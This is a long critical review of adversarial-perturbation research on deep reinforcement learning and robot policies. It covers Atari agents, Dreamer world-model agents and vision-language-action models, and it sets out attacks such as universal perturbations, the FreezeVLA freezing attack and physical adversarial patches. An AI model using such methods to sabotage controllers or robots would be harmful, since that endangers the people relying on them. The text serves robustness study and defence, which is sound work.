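Gradient perturbations require access to the network. Korkmaz asked in 2023 whether simple image changes, chosen without looking inside the policy, could harm performance as much. The policies were DQN variants with standard training, and each result averages ten runs. The optimised perturbation used for comparison came from the Carlini and Wagner method, which searches for the smallest pixel change that switches the action. Each entry below gives the impact, then the LPIPS distance from the original screen.

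| Game | Optimised perturbation | Rotation | Brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 at 0.066 | 1.4°: 0.997 at 0.052 | ×1.2, +40: 0.966 at 0.031 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 at 0.262 | 1.6°: 0.635 at 0.028 | ×0.9, +20: 0.913 at 0.011 |
| Pong | 0.995 at 0.613 | 3°: 0.990 at 0.102 | ×1.7, +40: 1.000 at 0.219 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 at 0.271 | 1.8°: 0.942 at 0.042 | ×2.4, −275: 0.951 at 0.215 |
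| TimePilot | 0.567 at 0.134 | 5°: 0.581 at 0.102 | ×2.4, −260: 0.663 at 0.105 |

Korkmaz also tested blurring, shifting the image by a pixel or two, compression artefacts and a slight change of perspective. Six changes in five games make 30 comparisons with the optimised perturbation. The ordinary change had the smaller LPIPS distance in 27 of them and at least as much impact in 24, although in JamesBond and TimePilot many of the differences in impact are within the margin of error. (Adversarially trained policies failed many of the same tests.)

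The comparison is less favourable to ordinary changes than it looks. The optimiser minimised pixel distance, which does not necessarily keep the LPIPS distance low. It was also designed only to switch the action, and the easiest action to switch to is often one whose Q-value is almost as high. That may be why its impact in JamesBond was only 0.451. A method that targeted the most harmful action might have had a larger impact.

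Some of the settings are hard to call imperceptible. On an 84-by-84 frame, a 5-degree rotation moves the corners by about five pixels. In BankHeist, the brightness setting turns black into a dark grey of 40 out of 255. The Riverraid setting multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If the software clips the result to the normal range, values below 115 become black and values above 221 become white. Two dark objects could then merge, and a person might play worse too. In that case the perturbation has removed information needed for the task, and the drop in score is weak evidence about hidden features.

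The 1.4-degree rotation in BankHeist is a better example. It moves the corners by about a pixel and a half, which is easy to miss without the original for comparison. The average score fell to 2 points, from roughly 850 judging by the other impacts. But the policy may have failed for a reason unrelated to invisible patterns. The emulator always draws the screen upright and in the same place, so a policy can learn to infer an object's position from the exact pixels it occupies. After a rotation, that position would be wrong. The object is still visible, and the explanation "it turned because the wall was there" could still hold if it were corrected to say where the policy located the wall.

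The table also has problems. The rotation distances for Pong and TimePilot are identical to four decimal places, including their errors, which is probably a copying mistake. Given the clean score that the other results imply, TimePilot's raw score of 3,150 points under rotation would mean an impact of about 0.67, but the table lists 0.58. More importantly, Korkmaz set the strength of each change separately for each game, and the tables include no random change of equal size. The results show that these policies fail under many kinds of small image change, but it is harder to judge from them whether the policies are sensitive to special directions.

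Frequency analysis showed that, in Riverraid, the optimised perturbation added fine detail, while the compression artefacts removed it and the change of perspective weakened broad patterns. So the policies are sensitive to more than faint high-frequency texture.

### How one altered action spreads

One wrong move changes the later screens, so much of the lost score can come after the move that the perturbation directly changed. In Pong, the policy may correct the paddle's position and lose nothing, or it may hit the ball at a different angle, which changes the rest of the game even if nobody perturbs its input again.

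Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly such differences grow. They used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$, which compares two runs that start almost identically. If the distance between the two states is $d_0$ at the start and $d_t$ after $t$ steps, then over a long run

$$d_t\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda_1 t}.$$

The approximation holds as long as the distance stays small. If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive, the difference between them grows exponentially at first. There is one such exponent for each dimension of the state. Young and Pugeault call the behaviour chaotic when $\lambda_1$ is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, so that the runs separate but stay within a limited region.

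The experiment used three kinds of trained agent (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks, with three training runs each. It tracked disturbances of $10^{-4}$ for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. On three simple tasks (moving a point, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small differences died out, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three agents were chaotic on the four tasks with a simulated walker or running cheetah.

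For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, $\lambda_1$ was 0.161. If this is a rate per step, a small difference doubles about every four steps, and a difference of $10^{-4}$ would reach 1 in about 57 steps. In another test, Young and Pugeault tilted the torso of a SAC-controlled walker by 0.0005 degrees at the start. The runs had clearly separated after 50 steps and ended with quite different total rewards.

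But a policy can do its job reliably even when its states diverge unpredictably. Dreamer V3 balanced the pole with an average reward of 979 out of 1,000, although its state exponent was positive. The reward exponents on the simple tasks were negative, and the cart and pole followed different paths that were equally good.

These results come from perturbing the simulated body rather than an image of it, so they show how errors spread but not how easily an invisible perturbation causes one. It is also unclear how much of the chaos is due to the neural network. Without a controller, the exponent was zero in every task, which Young and Pugeault take as evidence that the policies cause the instability. That comparison is weak for the walker, because a body lying on the floor is naturally insensitive to small disturbances, and any controller that made it walk might be chaotic. Their modified Dreamer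 V3, whose training penalised divergence, is better evidence that at least some of the chaos comes from the policy rather than the task. On the standing task, the modification reduced the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 with almost the same reward (962 instead of 973).

### Agents with a learned world model

The Atari policies are small by current standards and have no memory beyond four frames. Dreamer agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action, and use its predictions to train the policy. At each step they combine the new image with a memory of earlier ones. That memory might average out a brief perturbation or carry the error forward.

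In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. The agents worked from images in simulation, on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), which includes balancing and walking. Without perturbations, they succeeded in 97% to 100% of the MetaWorld tasks and scored 859 to 943 out of 1,000 on DMC.

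The benchmark computes perturbations for five different goals. They can

- shift the policy's actions away from its normal ones,
- make the policy less decisive,
- lower the agent's estimate of future reward,
- push its memory away from the normal state,
- or increase the mismatch between what the memory predicts and what the image indicates.

Zhang and colleagues used both single-step FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks, with random noise as a control, and averaged each result over 20 runs. They then averaged performance over a range of perturbation sizes, so a score of 1 means perfect performance at every size. The table compares random noise with the prediction-mismatch attack.

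| Agent | MetaWorld, random noise | MetaWorld, attack | DMC, random noise | DMC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.916 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.873 | 0.651 | 0.819 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.930 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.382 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.626 | 0.389 | 0.597 | 0.301 |

The attack damaged every agent considerably more than noise did, but it was seldom the most harmful of the five attacks. Lowering the estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the policy less decisive did the most in 28. R2-Dreamer was the most robust agent on average, but it averaged only 0.56 on MetaWorld and 0.38 on DMC under the five attacks.

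The control is especially informative for Dreamer-Pro. Its MetaWorld success fell from 0.97 without perturbations to 0.626 with random noise, so noise alone would account for more than half of its loss under the attack in the table. Without the control, the entire loss would have seemed to come from a special direction.

Attacks on the reward estimate work surprisingly well, probably because the estimate and the policy both take the same internal state as input, so a perturbation that disturbs one disturbs the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that corrupting the estimate destabilises behaviour, but a Dreamer agent uses the estimate to train its policy, not to choose actions afterwards, and the attacks came after training.

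It is again doubtful that the perturbations were imperceptible. The sizes tested included 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. If these are fractions of the full brightness range, as is usual, they correspond to about 10, 20 and 31 grey levels, and the smallest of these is 40 times the perturbation in the 2017 Atari tests. Someone would quite likely notice a change of 31 grey levels on a 64-by-64 image. The results are averaged over the sizes, so they don't show how much of the damage occurs at the smallest ones. ARB4WM therefore shows that world-model agents are sensitive to the direction of a perturbation, but it is weaker evidence that they fail under changes nobody can see.

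Timing mattered much as it had in Pong, and clean frames evidently let the agent recover. On four DMC tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.442 when the attack on its reward estimate covered every frame, 0.678 when it covered only the first half of the episode, and 0.737 when it covered only the second half. Attacking every second frame also gave 0.678, but attacking every sixth frame gave 0.940, higher than the agent's score with random noise on every frame (0.912).

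Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that persist in memory. That is plausible, but early errors can also persist in the state of the simulated body, since a walker that falls over early has to get up again. Clearing the memory halfway through without resetting the body would distinguish the two explanations.

Cleaning the images before the agent received them, with JPEG compression or median filtering (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours), recovered part of the lost performance. The benefit shrank when the attack accounted for the cleaning. Recovery varied by task and was smallest in pole balancing, probably because filtering also blurs the thin pole. Perturbations computed on one agent lowered the scores of the other three in the one task tested, but without a comparison to random noise, it is unclear how much of that drop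 depended on the perturbations' direction.

Zhang and colleagues measured saliency to test whether an attack changes which part of the image the policy responds to. They covered one small patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the policy's action changed. They used one frame of one task, in which an arm reaches for a target, and perturbations of 0.06. The table gives the share of the total effect that came from patches in the target region, and the distance in pixels from the target to the centre of the saliency map. The figures for the attacked frame are averages over all five attacks.

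| Agent | Share on target, clean | Share on target, attacked | Distance, clean | Distance, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% | 14.6 | 13.4 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% | 10.9 | 13.7 |

The share of saliency on the target fell for all four agents. The distance rose for two and fell for the other two, and the spread of the saliency hardly changed. The share on the target does not track robustness either. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent on average, had the smallest share before the attack and lost the largest fraction of it, while Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, had the largest share and lost the smallest fraction.

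One frame cannot establish a trend, and Zhang and colleagues treat these results as complementary evidence. There is no saliency map for a frame with random noise added, so any disturbance the size of the attack might reduce the share of saliency on the target. Researchers also dispute whether such maps reliably show what a policy uses. If the pattern held across many frames and exceeded the effect of noise, it would suggest that an explanation based on the target becomes less accurate under attack. It would not show that the explanation was wrong about the clean frame.

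### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models, among the newest deep neural policies, take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the carrot" and return motor commands. Most start from a network pretrained on images and text, then learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. The theory of non-robust features applies to them more directly than to Atari policies, because a demonstration supplies a correct action for each image.

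In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for image perturbations that make a vision-language-action model stop moving regardless of its instructions. They changed each pixel by at most four grey levels in images from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Their method alternates between changing the image to make the "stop" output more likely and rewording the instructions to make it less likely, so that the final image has to work even with the wordings that most resist stopping. The table gives the share of cases in which the model froze under new instructions.

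| Model | Random noise | Perturbation computed for one instruction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

These results are the clearest evidence that the sensitivity extends to recent policies. The perturbation is small, though not below the 8-bit limit, and the noise control is the same size. The π0 row also shows that a weak attack can be misleading, since π0 would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with the one-instruction perturbation. The rates measure freezing on simulated images, so they do not measure how often a physical robot would fail its task.

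Ordinary image changes seem to affect these policies less. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and a variant of π0 in simulation under 17 kinds of disturbance. Six of these altered the camera image, for example by blurring, rotating or shifting it. The models coped fairly well with disturbed input and became fragile to image changes only when the changes were strong.

 

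Small errors in the output were worse. Adding noise of 2.5% of the maximum to the motor commands cut the success rate of π0 to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that one mistake takes the robot into a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where it makes further mistakes.

Newer models still fail often when the image changes. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports success rates of 31% to 61% under visual perturbations for seven models, including π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Visual perturbations lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 56%. These rates are averages over a whole category of changes, so they cannot show whether a change too small to see would make a model fail.

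Most physical trials use changes that anyone could see. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a sphere with a computed surface texture in the robot's view. Across simulated and physical tests, the sphere lowered the average success rates of π0 and another model, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed a fixed patch from only the opening frames of a task and applied it to all the later ones. The patch significantly reduced success in simulation and on physical robots. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) describes earlier work in which noise and changes in brightness also reduced manipulation accuracy.

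Guo and colleagues tested a physical FR5 robot arm under four types of perturbation. A version of π0 trained to resist perturbations beat the standard one by 30 percentage points, even when both had learned from 100 demonstrations, so the standard version must have failed at least 30% of the time. None of these trials isolates an invisible change, which is hard to do with a physical camera. The camera adds noise and rounds every pixel to a whole grey level, so a faint pattern in the scene may never reach the network. An attacker would probably have to alter the digital image between the camera and the policy.

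### Sensitivity and its cause

The comparisons with random noise are strong evidence that the policies are sensitive to specific imperceptible changes, at least for perturbations computed from the gradient. They do not show that the policies learned to use these patterns, since changes aligned with the gradient would affect the outputs more than random ones even before training. A further control would run the same attack on untrained networks, or on networks trained with shuffled rewards. It would compare how large a perturbation is needed to switch the action, relative to the gap between the outputs. If trained policies were no easier to switch, their sensitivity would have little to do with what they learned.

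The size of the perturbation also matters. In the image classifiers that Crawford and colleagues studied, about half of the successful attacks with perturbations of one grey level exploited quirks of a single network. The Atari perturbations of 2017 were a quarter of that size. If policies resemble classifiers in this respect, the least perceptible perturbations are also the least likely to reveal a learned feature.

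One of the 2017 results supports an explanation in terms of visible objects. Huang and colleagues also let the attack concentrate its changes on a few pixels. The limit was an average change of 0.001 per input value, which in total is enough to turn about 28 black values white. In their Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. This is what we would expect if the paddle follows the ball. The invisible perturbations come from the same gradient and may also make the policy misread the ball's position, or they may act on a pattern unrelated to the ball, but we can't tell which from the lost point.

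## Experiments that reuse one sensitive direction elsewhere

If a perturbation exploits only a quirk of one network on one screen, it should do little harm on other screens and even less in other games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* tests this. Korkmaz computes a sensitive direction from a single game state and adds it to every state of a different episode. She also tests directions from one game on a policy trained for another.

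### The design and the definition behind it

The computation starts with a search for the smallest change to one state that switches the policy's action. Korkmaz keeps the direction $v$ of that change but gives it a fixed length $\kappa$. In each state $s'_i$ of the new episode, the policy then receives

$$s_i^*=s'_i+\kappa\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}.$$

For comparison, Korkmaz also computes a new direction for every state. The control is Gaussian noise of length $\kappa$, which Korkmaz set so that the noise hardly affects the score. This makes the control easy to interpret but does not ensure that the perturbation is invisible. The Pong policy Kos and Song tested could tolerate noise 20 times the size of an effective perturbation.

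A comparison with random shifts is also part of this paper's definition of a high-sensitivity direction. Write $J(u)$ for the expected total reward when the vector $u$ is added to every observation. Then $v$ qualifies if, for some $\epsilon>0$ and a random vector $r$ as long as $v$,

$$J(\epsilon v)\ll J(0),\qquad J(\epsilon r)\approx J(0).$$

Korkmaz rejects a simpler definition, under which $v$ only has to change the policy's action. Without labels for the correct action, there is no way to tell whether a change is harmful, so the final reward is the only objective measure of how well the policy plays.

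The definition counts only directions that lower a policy's score, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for understanding its decisions. A direction that changed half of those decisions without losing any points would not qualify, although anyone trying to explain them would want to know about it.

### Results within and between games

Korkmaz computes the directions with the Carlini and Wagner method and with its elastic-net variant. The variant also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which produces a sparser pattern. The table shows the average impact over ten episodes for policies with standard training.

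| Game | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini-Wagner, same game | Carlini-Wagner, other game | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
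| Pong | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, one direction from one state did far more damage than noise in all six games. Directions from another game also did more damage than noise in all six, though the margin of error is wide for TimePilot. This is striking because CrazyClimber and RoadRunner have almost nothing in common.

The Carlini-Wagner results are much less consistent. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, directions from another game had no more effect than noise. CrazyClimber is the most informative case because a direction from the game itself had an impact of 0.956, which shows that the policy was vulnerable to directions of this kind. In JamesBond, a direction from the game itself had no effect, while one from another game had an impact of 0.304. This result would be odd if each game had a stable set of sensitive features, but it may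 just mean that directions vary a lot from one sampled state to the next. The margins of error cover variation between episodes, but if all ten episodes used the same direction, they don't measure how much the impact would change with a direction from another state.

Korkmaz interprets the results to mean that the elastic-net method identifies high-sensitivity directions more consistently. But the patterns' sparsity may also matter. If a pattern covered only 100 of the 28,224 inputs, each of them would change about 17 times as much as a typical input under noise of equal length. The network could respond to a few strong spots as if they were game objects, as happened with the fake ball in Huang and colleagues' Pong example, and small bright objects matter in most Atari games. Gaussian noise does not control for this. A better control would move the pattern's values to random positions, which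 keeps its length and sparsity but destroys its arrangement.

Impact can also be a misleading measure of a policy's sensitivity. In JamesBond, computing a new elastic-net direction for every state had an impact of only 0.098, compared with 0.612 for the fixed direction. Korkmaz explains that the fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, whereas the changing directions led to different actions. Repeated errors of the same kind do more damage than scattered ones, so a high impact may reflect how the errors combine as much as how easily each decision changes.

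### Do the changed decisions reveal a learned feature?

The push towards one action is also Korkmaz's main evidence that the directions correspond to features the policy learned. At each step of a perturbed episode, Korkmaz compared the action the policy took with the one it would have taken in the same state without the perturbation. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changed decisions went to a single action, compared with 38.0% in BankHeist, 34.5% in JamesBond and 18.5% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 27.9% went to two actions that both move the player left. If a game uses all 18 joystick actions, an even spread would put about 6% on each of the 17 alternatives to the original action.

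Suppose that a policy has learned to treat a faint pattern as a sign that it should jump. Adding the pattern to unrelated screens should then make it jump on many of them, which is why Korkmaz reads a consistent shift as the mark of a learned feature. An even spread would not show that the policy had learned nothing. A faint pattern might mean that an enemy is near, which could call for a move left on one screen and a shot on another. (Strictly, if a consistent shift counts in favour of a learned feature, its absence must count at least slightly against one.)

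The 70.8% for CrazyClimber is the most impressive figure but probably the weakest evidence. Korkmaz reports that the agent got stuck in a state where almost any other action would have freed it, so the figure may reflect nearly the same decision counted repeatedly. JamesBond provides better evidence, because the perturbation replaced many different actions with the same one, and the actions the policy would normally have chosen were distributed much as usual. Even there, about two-thirds of the changed decisions went to actions other than that one.

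A consistent shift also has a simpler explanation, in line with the linear proposition. A fixed perturbation changes each sum in the network's first layer by the same amount in every state, except when pixels reach the limits of the brightness range. This could favour one action even in a network with random weights.

Image classifiers can also be misled on most inputs by a single fixed change, called a universal perturbation. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note that these perturbations usually push most images towards one class. They measured how much useful information the perturbations contain by repeating the mislabelled-dataset experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A network trained on ordinary perturbations, each computed for one photograph, reached 74.5% accuracy on real photographs in ten classes, while one trained on universal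 perturbations reached 23.2%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

In classifiers, perturbations that work on many inputs contain less of the useful signal, although they still contain some. This finding doesn't carry over directly to Korkmaz's directions, because each of those comes from a single state and turns out to work on others, while Park and colleagues optimised their perturbations to work on many images. But it is a reason not to treat a direction's effect across many states as a sign that it corresponds to a useful feature.

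### Universal perturbations from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the test between games, but the result is well supported within a single game. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, recorded one episode and kept the states in which the choice of action mattered most. In each of these states where the policy still picks its normal action, their method adds to a shared perturbation the smallest change that switches the action. It then trims the perturbation back to the norm bound, and repeats until the perturbation works in 95% of the states or the search reaches its limit.

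The experiments covered DQN, PPO and A2C policies in Pong, Breakout and Freeway (PPO and A2C both train a network that gives each action a probability). With changes of 0.004 per input, about one grey level, the perturbation cut the score by more than half in all nine combinations of algorithm and game. At 0.01, the DQN policy for Pong went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21, and in Freeway the score fell from 34 to 2.1. Random noise caused no significant drop. Because these perturbations are hard to see, the results are stronger evidence of sensitivity to imperceptible features than Korkmaz's noise-based limit.

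Another version of the experiment applied the same pattern to all four frames, and the Pong policy still lost by an average of 19.8 points. The pattern did not move between frames, so it probably did not work by imitating a moving ball.

Two Pong screens are nearly identical apart from the ball and paddles, which makes success within a game less surprising. Tekgul and Marchal tried a cruder method that averages the gradient over some recorded states. In Atari, it worked about as well as the single-pattern version, but on varied photographs it misled a classifier only 30% of the time, compared with 78% for a full universal perturbation. They attribute the better result in Atari to how predictable its episodes are.

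If a sensitive direction comes from the game, it should also work on other policies trained separately for that game. Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, looked for universal perturbations that do not transfer in this way, so that a policy's owner could use them to identify stolen copies. They found such perturbations, with changes of up to 0.05 per input, for all six policies they set out to protect in Pong and MsPacman. Exact copies chose the same action as the original in nearly all perturbed states, while separately trained policies did so in fewer than half on average. Pong copies trained for another 200 episodes still agreed with the original in 88% to 94% of states, but the learning rate was very low, so their weights may have barely changed.

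This shows that sensitive directions can depend on a particular set of weights rather than on the game. It doesn't show that they usually do, because the method selected perturbations that failed to transfer. In a more informative test without that selection, separately trained DQN policies in Pong chose the same perturbed action on average only 1% of the time, and no more than 7% even when the changes were ten times larger. The policy that normally played most like the original agreed with it 33% to 40% of the time. With PPO, average agreement was above 50%. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on the training algorithm, contrary to Korkmaz's conclusion.

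But a perturbation might make two policies lose by choosing different wrong actions. Some of Pong's six actions also move the paddle in the same way, so policies can choose different actions and still make the same move. The low agreement is therefore evidence mainly against a shared feature that makes every policy take a particular action.

Robot policies give a more direct comparison because the measure is task success. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that learned by imitating demonstrations in simulation. In the Lift task, a robot arm must pick up a cube, and in the Square task it must fit a square nut over a rod. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to about 16 grey levels, so they may have been visible. The table gives success rates under random noise, a universal perturbation computed from a separately trained policy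 of the same type, and one computed from the policy itself.

| Policy and task | Random noise | From a separate policy | From the policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, Lift | 100% | 77% | 7% |
| Diffusion Policy, Lift | 100% | 97% | 47% |
| VQ-BeT, Lift | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Plain imitation, Square | 64% | 7% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, Square | 96% | 12% | 1% |
| VQ-BeT, Square | 68% | 10% | 2% |

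When the perturbation came from another training run, most of the damage disappeared in Lift but most of it remained in Square, perhaps because Square requires such precision that even a weakened perturbation causes failure. So whether a perturbation appears to transfer may depend on the precision required, even if it disturbs the network equally in both tasks.

Perturbations often transferred between policy types better in one direction than the other. On the Square task, perturbations from Diffusion Policy cut the success rate of plain imitation to 4% and of VQ-BeT to 22%, but perturbations from the other types left Diffusion Policy at 87% to 93%. All the policies used the same image encoder design, and Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features or from similar architectures, training objectives or behaviour.

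### Do the directions belong to the games?

Korkmaz draws a stronger conclusion, describing the learned features as "decoupled from states, MDPs, training algorithms and the architectural differences" (the MDPs here are the games) and attributing the sensitive directions to the learning environment. These two statements are in tension. If a direction worked because of something in CrazyClimber, it should stop working in a game that lacks it, so a direction that works in both games must depend on something they share.

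The games do have a lot in common apart from their content:

- **Images.** They all come from the same emulator, with large flat areas and small bright objects, and the software normally preprocesses them in the same way.
- **Architecture.** The standard Atari network scans the frame with 8-by-8 filters that move four pixels at a time. A pattern that repeats every four pixels looks the same to a filter at every position, so its effects can add up in any game.
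- **Training.** Korkmaz trained the policies with the same algorithm, Double DQN with prioritised replay, which revisits some stored samples more often than others.

The conclusion is more plausible if "environment" means the whole Arcade Learning Environment, but it is then hard to distinguish from the claim that networks of similar design react similarly to similar images. That claim could be true even if the shared patterns don't help a policy score points.

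Korkmaz tested different architectures, but only in Pong and only with close relatives. A direction from one variant of Double DQN had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants, and directions from another game had impacts of 0.966 to 0.995. The variants differ in how they select training samples or in how the last layers calculate Q-values, so they probably process the image in much the same way. Pong is also a poor test, because almost every computed direction destroys its score. (The paper reports transfer to adversarially trained policies too, which also leaves these explanations open.)

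Researchers could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could first train policies for the same games with a very different network, such as one that doesn't scan the image with small filters. If the old directions stopped working, the architecture would be the likely reason they had transferred, but if they still worked, the images or a learned feature would be a more likely reason.

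The shuffled-reward control could distinguish between those two possibilities. The experimenter would take directions from normally trained policies and add them to the inputs of a network trained with shuffled rewards, where no pattern could have helped it score. If the directions switched this network's actions as easily as those of normally trained policies, relative to the gap between each network's Q-values, then the patterns would not need to be useful for playing the game to have this effect.

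Suppose a direction makes the RoadRunner policy move left. To test this action shift, the experimenter would swap the numbers of the left and right joystick actions and train a new policy. If the direction corresponds to a feature of the game that means "move left", it should also make the new policy move left, even though moving left is now a different network output. Each test would need directions from many states, with rearranged versions of those directions as controls.

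## Maps of where a policy is sensitive

A sensitivity map gives each pixel a number for how strongly the policy reacts to a change there. It shows which parts of the screen the policy responds to, whereas transfer experiments measure only how many points the policy loses when a sensitive direction is applied to other screens. Of the three methods Korkmaz has proposed for making these maps, KMAP and HMAP blank one pixel at a time, while RA-NLD, from the 2024 paper, combines gradients from many screens.

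### Blanking one pixel at a time

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, sets a single pixel to zero, which makes it black, and checks which action the policy now prefers. KMAP then looks up the Q-value of that action on the original screen:

$$\mathcal{K}(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big).$$

Here $a^*$ is the policy's normal choice in state $s$, and $Z_{i,j}(s)$ is the same state with pixel $(i,j)$ blanked. The result is zero unless blanking the pixel changes the action, in which case it is the future reward the policy loses, as estimated by its own Q-values. The algorithm repeats this for every pixel and keeps a running total, presumably over many states.

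In the Pong example from Mnih and colleagues, a pixel that switched the action while the ball was far away would add almost nothing to the map, but one that switched it from "up" to "down" when the ball was close would add about 1.6. KMAP therefore gives the most weight to switches that are most harmful by the policy's own estimates.

HMAP compares action probabilities instead. It converts the Q-values with a softmax,

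$$\pi(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}},$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how much of the probability goes to the best action (a low temperature gives it nearly all). It then calculates the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after blanking:

$$\mathcal{H}(i,j)=-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\log \pi(Z_{i,j}(s),a).$$

HMAP can register a change in the action probabilities even if the preferred action stays the same. But if blanking a pixel has no effect, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{H}$ still equals the entropy of the original probabilities, which measures how undecided the policy was. With six equally likely actions, this baseline is $\ln 6\approx1.79$ for every pixel, and the effect of blanking the pixel is added to it. Subtracting the baseline would give zero for pixels with no effect.

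Neither method is well suited to finding sensitivity to invisible changes. In the linear Pong example, where every weight has a size of 0.01, blanking one pixel in all four frames shifts the score by at most 0.04. If "up" leads "down" by 0.5, no single pixel can switch the action, and KMAP is zero everywhere. Yet moving every input by one grey level, a change nobody can see, shifts the score by 1.11, which is more than enough to switch the action.

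Blanking also changes brighter pixels more than darker ones, and it leaves black pixels unchanged. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead blurs a small area around each pixel. This removes local detail without adding a black dot, and it also alters dark pixels next to bright objects.

### Sensitive pixels in four games

Korkmaz applied both methods to policies with standard and adversarial training. In RoadRunner, the policy with standard training was most sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen that the agent cannot visit. The adversarially trained policy was sensitive to a column of pixels instead.

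The RoadRunner map is the most striking, because someone explaining a move would probably not mention a place the player can never go. But such a place can still hold useful information. In BankHeist, the policy with standard training was sensitive to a block of 15 pixels in the fuel gauge. The player cannot enter the gauge either, but a good policy might well use it, because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. The RoadRunner result would be more convincing if the paper identified what the sensitive rows display.

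The adversarially trained BankHeist policy was sensitive to a similar block, and Korkmaz interprets this as a sensitivity that survived adversarial training. However, the second block is three pixels from the first along one axis and six along the other, so the two do not overlap. The blocks reflect the same feature only if the fuel gauge covers both.

In Freeway, the policy with standard training was sensitive to pixels in the area where the agent plays, while the map for the adversarially trained policy was a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerability from the features that matter for good play. RoadRunner does not fit this hypothesis well, because there the policy with standard training had the pattern that seemed irrelevant to play. The grid may also come from the network's design, since filters that move four pixels at a time could easily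 produce one.

Two numbers measure how concentrated each map is. The first, "sparsity", is the sum of the absolute values of the map's entries divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels are equally sensitive and the rest are zero, it equals $\sqrt{k}$, so a lower sparsity means a more concentrated map. A flat map of 84 by 84 pixels has a sparsity of 84. The second is the entropy of the map after a softmax turns its entries into shares that add up to 1. The entropy is near 0 if one pixel has almost all of the total, and $\ln(84\times84)\approx8.86$ for a flat map.

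| Game | KMAP sparsity, standard | KMAP sparsity, adversarial | KMAP entropy, standard | KMAP entropy, adversarial | HMAP entropy, standard | HMAP entropy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 8.83 | 0.08 | 8.86 | 0.57 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 8.86 | 0.54 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 8.86 | 8.57 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

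The table leaves out HMAP's sparsity because it was between 83.9 and 84.0 in all eight cases, almost exactly that of a flat map. The starting value HMAP gives every pixel probably explains this. Six of the eight HMAP entropies also match a flat map. Adding the same amount to every pixel does not affect this entropy, so the differences between pixels must also have been tiny in those six cases. Korkmaz also considers KMAP the better measure, because it records actual changes in the policy's decision.

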